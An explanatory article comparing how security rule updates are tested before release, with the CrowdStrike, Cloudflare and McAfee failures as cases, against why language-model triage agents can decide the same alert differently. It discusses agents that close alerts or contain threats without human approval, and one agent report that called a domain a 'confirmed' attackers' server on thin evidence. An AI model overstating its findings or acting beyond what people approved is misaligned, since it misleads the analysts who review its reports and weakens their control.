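# Testing security rule updates and testing the decisions of language-model response agents

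## What is the difference between a rule update and an agent's decision?

Security software acts on computers in two ways. In the older way, a vendor writes a rule, tests it and sends it to every customer, and the software on each machine applies it as written. In the newer way, a language model examines each alert, looks for evidence and chooses a response. A bad update can cause damage everywhere within hours, as when one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. A model's mistakes seem likely to affect one customer at a time, but whether that makes them less dangerous depends on how each kind of decision is made and what people can check beforehand.

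### The work of a security team

Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers and networks for signs of a break-in. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral researchers worked as analysts for about fourteen months alongside ten to twenty student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. Most of the work was triage, which means going through alerts and deciding whether each one points to a real attack.

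An alert is an automatic notice that some activity has matched a description of something suspicious. A signature describes a known threat by its traits, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A rule states a condition, such as a program starting from a particular folder, and often what the software should do when the condition is met. Vendors send customers signatures, rules and settings in files called content updates, which change what the installed software looks for without changing its program code. Customers can also add their own rules, usually in a system that collects logs from many machines and raises an alert when an entry matches a rule.

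Many alerts are harmless, though estimates of the share vary widely. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a triage system made of several cooperating agents, cites false-alarm rates close to 99% from a study of analysts and 40–45% from industry reports. The gap may come partly from differences in what people count as false. The paper distinguishes between alerts about suspicious but expected behaviour, alerts raised by a flawed rule, alerts caused by bad data, and alerts with too little evidence to settle.

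Every alert takes up an analyst's time, even a harmless one, and much of the appeal of agents is the time they save. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 paper on the same university team, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed work on eight real alerts. Each alert took between nine and eighteen minutes by hand, and about 40% less time on average with an agent's help.

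Entry-level analysts in that SOC either close an alert or pass it to more experienced colleagues, who investigate further and choose the response. A response action changes a system, for example by isolating a computer (cutting it off from the network), blocking an internet domain, or resetting an account. Closing an alert also counts as a response action because it ends the investigation. A team or an agent can therefore take a wrongful action against something harmless, or make a wrongful closure, which dismisses an alert about a real attack and leaves the intruder in place.

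### One alert, two paths

Suppose a remote-management tool, which lets a technician control a computer from a distance, starts on a company's file server at 2 a.m. Administrators use such tools every day, and so do intruders, partly because legitimate software attracts little notice.

The vendor has shipped a rule that isolates any server on which a program with this tool's name starts outside its usual installation folder. Tonight the tool has started from a downloads folder. The security software compares the new process's name and path with the rule's pattern, finds a match and cuts the server off, all in well under a second. It would do this even if the company had approved maintenance for that hour, because the rule checks only the name and path. If the tool had started from its usual folder, the rule would have done nothing, no matter who started it.

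An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a log search, and uses the result to choose its next step. Given the same event, it might begin by looking up which account started the program, and find that the account belongs to a contractor. It searches the account's recent logins, then checks the file's fingerprint against a database of known malware and finds no match. Next it reads the change ticket, where IT staff announce planned work. The ticket allows maintenance on "the storage servers" between 1 and 4 a.m., which probably covers this machine. But the contractor has logged in from an address that the account has never used before. The agent weighs this evidence, which might make a good human analyst hesitate too, and either isolates the server or closes the alert as harmless.

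Banstola and colleagues reproduce a similar, real investigation from the university. The alert was about a machine in contact with an outside address that a signature had linked to a known backdoor. The agent pulled the network logs and looked up the address and its domain on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address. The agent then traced the traffic to an internal address, and from there to a device and its owner. In its report, the agent treated the domain as a confirmed attackers' server, judged the machine likely compromised, and recommended containing it and blocking the domain and address. Whether 17 out of 95 is enough for "confirmed" is a matter of judgement, and in this design a person reviewed the report before any action was taken.

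### Variation from chance and variation from context

The rule's path is deterministic, meaning that the same complete input always gives the same output. The complete input includes the version of the rule, the version and settings of the software that applies it, and the state of the machine. The same rule can therefore isolate a server because of a tool at one company and ignore that tool at another, where the technician installed it in the usual place. A deterministic rule can still be wrong, and one that wrongly isolates the file server tonight will do so again whenever the same circumstances recur, on any machine.

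An agent can make different decisions on the same alert even when its inputs are identical. For example, a team might freeze every log, login record and ticket as they stood at 2 a.m. and run the agent on the alert ten times. If it closes the alert seven times and isolates the server three times (the numbers are invented), the difference is due to chance alone. This run-to-run variation comes from how models select words and from the hardware and software that run them.

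Context variation is instead a change in the answer caused by a change in the surrounding data, its wording or its order. For example, an agent might isolate a server when one company's change ticket mentions "the storage servers", but not when another company's ticket lists the machine by name. Customers want much of this variation. In *Agentic Automation*, the documentation for agents in its security platform, Google says that hard-coded automation struggles when information is missing or a case is new, and offers agents as the solution. An agent that ignored the change ticket would have little advantage over the rule. The variation becomes a problem when the answer depends on something that should not matter, such as the order of two log entries in a list.

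In practice, chance and context are hard to tell apart from outside. According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, an investigation starts by default five minutes after the alert, to allow for events that are still arriving, and customers can extend the delay to twenty minutes. The agent's findings therefore depend partly on when it investigates. Analysts can also re-run an investigation, and the product lists each run separately. If two runs on the file server reach different verdicts, analysts can tell whether chance or a late log entry caused the difference only if someone kept a frozen copy of the data.

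### Who tests what, and when

A rule exists as a finished file before it takes effect, so the vendor can load it onto test machines, run it against collections of malicious and harmless programs, and then ship that same file. Customers can sometimes inspect rules in advance too. In February 2026, Microsoft gave administrators ten days to review six new rules for quieting low-priority alerts in its Defender security product before the rules switched on by default (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators could disable the rules at any time.

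Unlike a rule update, the agent's decision about the file server does not exist before release. The agent makes it only after 2 a.m., and it may depend on a ticket that somebody typed the previous afternoon. Before release, the vendor can test the model, its instructions and its tools on old or invented alerts, but those tests only measure how often the agent gets such alerts right.

The published measures are rates of agreement with experts across many alerts. Google continuously compares its agent's verdicts with those of human experts, from its Mandiant incident-response staff and its customers, on the same alerts, and calls the result "verdict alignment". CrowdStrike likewise defines its triage agent's accuracy as agreement with the decisions of its own expert response team. Agreement with experts is a sensible measure, although experts also make mistakes. However, a high rate does not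 establish what the agent will do with a particular alert.

Customers can also change an agent after the vendor has tested it. Microsoft lets analysts correct its triage agent's verdicts on reported emails and store each correction as a "lesson" in the agent's memory, which then influences later verdicts on similar emails. At the university, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts kept several versions of the agent's standing instructions and switched between them from one investigation to the next. The agent that handles an alert at one organisation may therefore differ from the agent at another, and from the one the vendor tested.

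### What agents may do without approval in 2026

Closing alerts is the clearest case of an action that a widely sold agent already takes alone. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. If it finds a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it finds a real threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. According to documentation from May 2026, the agent covered emails that users report as phishing or malware, with support for many cloud alerts and three types of identity alert in preview. By November, Microsoft (2026) said the agent could reach a verdict on about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, though it closes only those it judges to be false alarms. Analysts therefore mainly check the alerts that the agent considers real. They review a wrongly closed alert only if they go back to the resolved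 alerts, where the agent leaves a tag and a written explanation.

Vendors differ in how much control people keep over isolating machines and locking accounts. Microsoft's separate investigation agent recommends such steps, and people approve the critical ones. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* describes a stricter rule, under which sensitive actions never run without a user's explicit approval. But the company's *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX* leaves it to customers to mark actions that change production systems as sensitive, so the safeguard depends partly on whether they mark them correctly. CrowdStrike uses "bounded autonomy" for a similar arrangement, in which the customer sets when and how automated actions occur.

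Google lets customers put an agent inside a playbook, a workflow that runs a series of response steps, and set the agent's step to run automatically. In Google's example, a verdict of "true positive" leads to steps such as isolating the computer or blocking the user. If the verdict is "false positive", the playbook closes the alert when the agent's confidence is high and otherwise sends it to an analyst. The example sets no confidence threshold for the steps that follow a "true positive". Google says elsewhere that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions, but TechInformed pointed out that the company's announcement did not include false-positive rates or detailed criteria for when containment needs a person's approval.

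Some products already act against threats without human approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reported in July that the security firm Blackpoint had put on general sale an agent that autonomously contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced "vulnerability shielding", a preview feature that is on by default. It uses AI to choose a narrow temporary protection for a system with an unpatched flaw, and during an active attack it applies controls autonomously. Microsoft does not call this feature an agent, and automatic containment need not involve a language model, but the feature does put an AI system's choice of protection into effect without anyone approving it first.

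The university's agent is one of the more cautious designs. All its tools are read-only, so a bad run only wastes an investigation, and a human closes every ticket. The agent still had a good deal of influence. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases.

Organisations are under pressure to respond faster. Microsoft contrasts a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days in late 2025 with comparable recent activity that spread from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, responds to faster, AI-driven intrusions by urging organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". A company can rehearse isolating its file server and confirm that the server comes back afterwards,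 but the rehearsal does not show whether isolating it is the right decision on a given night.

### The claim in four premises

The view that an agent's scattered errors are a smaller problem than a faulty update's simultaneous ones can now be put more exactly. It rests on four premises:

1. **Rule updates can be fully tested.** Before release, a vendor can find the faults that would matter. This is the advantage a customer gives up by letting an agent decide instead.
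2. **Agent errors in different places are independent.** If one company's agent wrongly closes the file-server alert, that makes it no likelier that another company's agent will do the same.
3. **Each error is small.** It costs one server a few hours offline, or lets one intruder through at one organisation.
4. **Someone notices each error and corrects it.** The server comes back, the closed alert gets a second look, and the mistake does not sit there while others join it.

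These can fail separately. For instance, errors might be independent and individually small but still accumulate for months at a company where nobody reviews closed alerts.

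## How completely can a rule update be tested before release?

Vendors can test an update more thoroughly for engine failures than for wrong matches. In an engine failure, the update makes the security software itself crash or stop. In a wrong match, the software runs the rule as written, but the rule matches something harmless. Testing for engine failures can be nearly complete, because a tester can often sort the possible inputs into a few classes and try each one. Testing for wrong matches can only be partial, because nobody has a list of all harmless files and behaviours.

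### The crash of July 2024

CrowdStrike's software on each computer, which the company calls a sensor, includes an interpreter that reads rules from content updates called channel files. Each rule follows a template with a fixed number of fields. The rule's author fills each field with either a pattern that some property of an event must match or a wildcard that accepts anything.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes (channels Windows programs use to pass data to each other). The rules for this template were delivered in Channel File 291. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. Any rule with a pattern in field 21 would make the interpreter try to read a value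 that did not exist.

The mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months because every test and every early rule had a wildcard in field 21. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases with hand-selected data. The template also passed a stress test on 5 March, which ran a rule matching any possible value on various operating systems and workloads. CrowdStrike shipped one rule that day and three more in April, and all four worked.

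On 19 July the company added two more rules, one of which had a pattern in field 21. A program called the Content Validator checked both before release and found nothing wrong, because it compared them with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the rules without further tests, none of them relevant to field 21: the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules.

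The update went out at 04:09 UTC. On each machine that loaded it, the next named-pipe event made the interpreter read a 21st entry from a list of 20, and the memory past the end of the list did not contain a valid address. The interpreter runs in a kernel driver, which is part of the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet fetched the file but did not repair those that had already crashed. The number of sensors online did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

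### How many tests would have been enough?

Whether a rule can cause a crash like this one depends on which fields hold a wildcard and which hold a pattern, and hardly at all on a pattern's exact text. The interpreter has to read a field's value only if the field holds a pattern. Each of the template's 21 fields therefore has two cases, so all possible rules fall into 2^21, or 2,097,152, combinations.

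Twenty-one tests would be enough, rather than two million, if each had a pattern in one field and wildcards in the other twenty. The test with a pattern in field 21 would have made the interpreter try to read the missing value, provided that the tester also triggered a named-pipe event for the rule to examine. A single test with patterns in all 21 fields might also have worked, but it is less reliable because an interpreter that stops comparing at the first mismatch may never reach field 21.

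One test per field finds only the faults that a single field can trigger. It would miss a crash that needed patterns in both field 3 and field 17, for example. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) summarises research at the US standards institute NIST showing that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that failures needing three or more are progressively rarer. Covering every pair of fields also takes few tests. There are 210 pairs among 21 fields, each with four combinations of wildcard and pattern, but every test covers one combination for all 210 pairs at once, so eight well-chosen tests are enough. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that this approach can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

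This still doesn't guarantee that an update won't cause a crash. The classes depend on how well the tester understands the engine, and a crash can also depend on things outside the rule. For example, in the code that CrowdStrike published from its crash analysis, the interpreter checked whether a list entry was zero before using it, and skipped the read if it was. If the memory beyond the list had happened to hold a zero on the test machine, even the right test might have missed the fault.

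CrowdStrike added the missing tests and fixed the engine. Its automated tests now put a pattern in each field of every template, which is the 21-test approach. It also tests every new rule instead of relying on the template's test. Since 27 July 2024, its build tools have checked that the number of fields in a template's definition matches the number of values in the code. The company planned to add a similar check to the validator by 19 August.

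CrowdStrike changed the sensor to supply the missing 21st value and, on 25 July, added a bounds check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of its list. It planned to make both fixes available for existing sensors by 9 August. The bounds check is arguably more useful than any of the tests, because it works regardless of which rule arrives or what is in memory.

### A file that no person wrote

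Programs generate some content updates, and can do so too often for anyone to review each version. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A machine-learning model computes the score from a list of traits, called features, and a database query regenerates the list every five minutes.

This list took down much of Cloudflare's network on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed permissions in the database. The query then began to return duplicate rows, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that routes traffic had reserved memory for only 200 features, and its code did not handle the error that a longer list produced. The software stopped, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites saw error pages.

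This was an engine failure, and one test with a list of 201 features would have exposed it. Checking the length of each new list before it left the database would also have prevented it. Cloudflare had not guarded against a malformed list because its own systems had produced it. Among other fixes, the company promised to check such files as strictly as user input.

The database was updated gradually, but this did not help. Only the updated parts produced bad lists, so the network received either a good list or a bad one every five minutes, and it repeatedly failed and recovered. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because of this pattern and partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down too. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. The company stopped distributing new lists at 14:24, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30.

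Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of ordinary visitors. A test that looked only for crashes would have missed these wrong matches, even though the same file caused an engine failure in the newer version.

### Why nobody can test for every wrong match

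In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released signature file 5958 to detect W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. According to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), the signature also matched svchost.exe, a valid part of Windows, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. McAfee's software then tried to clean or quarantine the file. Krebs on Security (2010) collected reports on the day of the release that affected computers were restarting repeatedly or losing their network connection.

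The antivirus engine had applied the signature correctly, so testing the engine for crashes could not have found the fault. A tester needed to scan the harmless file on the right version of Windows with the right version of McAfee's product. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* quotes a notice to customers in which McAfee admitted that its tests had left out that combination, Service Pack 3 with VirusScan Enterprise 8.7.

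McAfee's account of its testing changed within two days. A spokesperson first told reporters that the update had "passed our quality testing", as eWeek reported. McAfee executive Barry McPherson then said that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010). *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), an IT worker's notes on a session with a McAfee engineer, adds that an employee had altered the environment to match a government customer's and that nobody had restored it. These accounts are compatible, since the file passed because the test environment no longer contained the setup on which it would have failed.

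This wrong match was easier to prevent than most, because Windows system files make up a finite list, and a vendor can scan all of them, in every supported version, before each release. McAfee promised extra checks for any release that affects critical system files. But most harmless files are not on any such list, because companies write programs for their own use and suppliers release new versions every day. A clean scan of ten million known files cannot rule out a match with a program that one hospital wrote for itself. After the incident, McAfee also planned a laboratory that would test updates against the home-built programs of customers who sent in a copy of their standard installation.

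Rules about behaviour are even harder to test. For instance, the rule that isolates the file server does so during approved maintenance as well as during an intrusion, and isolating it during maintenance is a mistake. The vendor can run the rule on a sample of real machines and count how often it interrupts legitimate work, but this produces an error rate, as tests of an agent do. A customer who replaces a rule with an agent therefore gives up less certainty about wrong matches than the premise suggests. The rule still has the advantage that anyone who finds a wrong match can reproduce it and check that a correction works.

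Estimates of the damage in 2010 varied. McAfee initially said that the fault had affected less than 0.5 per cent of its consumer and business accounts. It would not say how many machines were affected, and IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions outside guesses as high as 300,000. A security expert told Dark Reading that one Swedish telephone company had lost the use of 17,000 machines.

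### What a canary group catches

A staged rollout can reduce the harm from faults that tests miss. The vendor sends a change to a small canary group first, and to wider groups only if no harm appears. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike staged the release of its program code but not of its content updates. New sensor versions went to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

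Cloudflare had the same gap. It released software in stages, but its configuration changes reached the entire network within seconds, according to its plan for preventing further outages. By the time it published that plan, a second near-instant change, on 5 December 2025, had disrupted about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026).

Both companies had skipped the stages for speed. In its account of the November outage, Cloudflare still called it critical to send out the feature list often and quickly, because attackers change their tactics. It conceded in its later plan that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. In May 2026 it announced that safer procedures for configuration changes were in place (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2026). CrowdStrike has also added stages for its content updates and lets customers choose when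 and where to install them.

A canary group would almost certainly have caught the fault in Channel File 291. The file crashed Windows machines with a recent sensor as soon as a named-pipe event occurred, so a hundred such machines would probably have shown the problem within minutes. But a canary group can miss a fault that depends on a rare configuration. If a share *q* of all machines has the configuration, the chance that a random sample of *n* machines includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

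| Share of machines that the fault affects | Chance of at least one in a canary group of 100 | In a group of 1,000 | In a group of 10,000 | Machines affected if all 10 million customers' machines get the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 million |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 99% | almost 100% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 1,000 |

McAfee's estimate of half of one per cent corresponds to the middle row, if accounts are a fair guide to machines. A random group of 1,000 would then very probably have included an affected computer. But canary groups are rarely random. They tend to consist of the vendor's own computers and those of willing customers, and many of these may use default settings. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) notes that the fault apparently affected only machines with a scanning option that was off by default.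 A canary group with default settings would have missed it at any size. Machines within one organisation also tend to have the same setup, so a thousand machines from two companies may be little better than two machines. (For agents the calculation has to allow for chance as well, since the same machine may get a wrong decision on one run and not on the next.)

Even when the canary group includes an affected machine, someone has to notice the harm before the rollout continues. Crashes are easy to notice because the machines stop reporting. A wrong match can look like a successful detection until a user complains. In its new stages, CrowdStrike looks for sudden rises in false positives as well as for crashes and slowdowns, but a few extra quarantined files at a few companies would not be a sudden rise. Other faults take time to appear. After McAfee's update, some customers told a security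 supplier they feared that machines with the faulty file would fail weeks or months later, when a particular process started.

Customers can also run their own canary group. Jason's notes include a recommendation to try each signature file on a cross-section of an organisation's machines before releasing it to the rest. This tests the file on unusual configurations that the vendor has never seen, though it takes staff time and delays the newest signatures on the other machines. Another recommendation was to wait for other organisations to find the problems, but Jason points out that this stops working if everybody does it.

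### The outages of November 2026

Twenty-one tests would have taken CrowdStrike very little effort, but it did not run them, apparently because nobody had thought of that case. Vendors and customers may also skip tests they know about because they feel they cannot wait. Several American officials and executives raised this possibility after a run of outages in November 2026. Apple's iCloud services failed on the 10th, and Microsoft 365 failed on the 12th. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide. JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in to the bank on the 16th, and on the 17th CNN reported that the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified internal network was down.

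The suspected cause was a rush to install patches, which are changes to program code that close security flaws. AI models have made such flaws much quicker to find. The link between patches and the outages comes from several people, and they did not all make the same claim:

- A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, connected botched patches with the NSA and banking outages, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*.
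- Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, attributed "some of the recent outages" to a "deluge of patches", without naming which.
- The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, and Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, passed the story on. But it rests on three anonymous sources, as Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) found, and Crosscheck rated the claim misleading.

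In *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*, Gatz (2026) reports Warner's explanation alongside the different ones the organisations gave. Microsoft's preliminary report described a months-old server bug that routine network changes had exposed, and the company said the problem was unrelated to AI. The US transportation secretary blamed a new router for the halt to flights, though the FAA was still investigating the root cause. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, the NSA cited scheduled maintenance, and Apple disclosed no cause.

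A software bug or scheduled maintenance could still involve a patch, so Warner's office may be right about the NSA and the banks. Microsoft's and the FAA's explanations fit the theory less well. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and by 18 November none of the organisations had published a final report. US officials also said they had no sign of a common cause.

The November outages are relevant here because of what security staff said about testing under pressure. They are not evidence of how well a signature or rule can be tested, because patches change program code and content updates do not. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there is not always time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages,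 experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without the full cycle of tests. According to the same report, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

Vendors of security rules work under similar pressure, since a signature is most useful while an attack is spreading. But of the roughly 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 1,363 that attackers were known to have exploited. Most patches could probably have waited for a full round of tests, but it is often hard to know which ones can wait on the day they arrive.

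## Why can the same agent treat the same alert differently?

An agent might isolate the file server on one run and close the alert on the next, mainly because language models choose their words partly at random. Even without random choice, rounding differences in the computers that run the model can change some words. An early difference can change the rest of the investigation. The decision also depends on the data around the alert, including details that should make no difference.

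### A weighted draw for every word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step known as sampling.

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with score *s* gets a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*). This is equivalent to raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T*, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

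Suppose the agent has gathered its evidence about the file server, and the next token will be either "close" or "isolate". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 70% and 30% (again, the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.49 and 0.09, then rescales them to 84% and 16%.

| Temperature | Probability of "close" | Probability of "isolate" |
|---|---|---|
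| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula does not work at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This makes the agent more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If an intruder had stolen the contractor's password, closing the alert would be a mistake, and the agent would now make it on every run instead of on 70% of them.

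A model usually writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and the software draws each one in the same way. Two runs can therefore produce different reasoning before the verdict, so the chance of "close" may no longer be 70% in both.

Developers cannot always lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. The guide adds that even on earlier models, a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". According to an error message that users quote in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a GPT-5 model also accepts only the default temperature of 1.

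### Rounding on a busy server

A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. This is fairly realistic, since bfloat16, a common number format for language models, keeps only two or three significant digits.

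The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch and divides the arithmetic among the small processors on a graphics chip (GPU). Each processor can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each long sum among them and combines the results at the end. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

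The difference usually has no effect on the text. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues the text from a different token.

In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

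Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's processors finish, previously a popular explanation for the differences, plays no part when a model generates text. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. On this account, the server always produces the same output for the same batch of requests, but a customer cannot see or control the other requests in the batch.

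This is probably the main cause, but not the only one. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one request alone on an Nvidia H100 chip and still got different outputs on repeated runs until they switched off one of the chip's default software components. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to put another token ahead.

Batch effects also change the actions an agent would take. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required a function call, which is how an agent uses a tool. Changing only the arrangement of the batch changed the call in two of them. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. These shares are small, but a large SOC may process thousands of alerts a day, and an agent makes several calls for each one.

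Hardware can cause much larger differences. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models at a temperature of zero on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The abstract reports up to 9% variation in accuracy, which is the standard deviation across the 12 setups for a small reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

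The AIME figure is an extreme case, partly because the test has only 30 problems. Nine percentage points is about three problems, and the same model varied by only about one point on a larger set of maths problems. Long reasoning also gives a rounding difference more chances to affect the answer. Two models that answered without long reasoning varied by about two points on the AIME. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the variation on the AIME almost disappeared.

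### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab removed the batch effect by rewriting three of the model's operations so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also slowed the server, so that a test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26. After the researchers improved one of the operations, the test took 42 seconds.

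Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer the same protection as an option. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is in beta and its developers have tested it on specific models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that is off by default. Both programs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With the mode on, the same request and seed give the same response even at a temperature above zero, so an agent's responses can be repeatable even with sampling on.

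LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, recommended using it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because of the slowdown. One deterministic request may also slow other users' requests on the same server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and the total fell to about 415 tokens a second. They suggest that this slowdown may be why deterministic operation was still largely confined to debugging and verification.

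More recent methods are much cheaper, at least in their developers' own tests:

| Source | Method | Time compared with normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Its own changes to vLLM | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.3 times on average |
| Qi and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
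| Qi and colleagues, November 2026 | BlockLock | 1.05 to 1.07 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The rows can't be compared directly because the tests used different models, hardware and workloads. Xin and colleagues ran larger models spread over four GPUs, which may explain why they found the existing modes so slow. Detent keeps the fast versions of the arithmetic and fixes only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. BlockLock gives a protected request the same position and dimensions in every batch. Its guarantee covers one batch size on one type of hardware, so moving the agent to a different type of GPU could still change the agent's answers.

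Cost may therefore soon stop being a good reason to run agents without this protection. But only whoever runs the model can turn it on, and a company that buys an agent often depends on a model hosted by someone else. Some hosts offer a partial substitute. For example, Cohere lets developers set a seed so that consecutive identical requests return the same tokens, but it warns that model updates may invalidate the seed.

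### One different search

Small differences grow as a model writes, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. In most cases, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched after it.

Differences between runs can also grow because an agent's output determines which data it reads next. Suppose that on one run the agent searches the contractor's logins for the past 24 hours and finds one at 11 p.m. from an unfamiliar address. On another run it searches only the past hour and finds nothing unusual. Both searches are reasonable and return correct results, but the agent now has different evidence on each run. On the first, it may go on to investigate the address, while on the second it may read the maintenance ticket and close the alert.

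*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this kind of divergence on office tasks such as finding emails and scheduling meetings. Six models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. The tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tools in different runs had an average similarity of 0.87, while the details that the models gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, at 0.69. In 60% of the cases where two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps.

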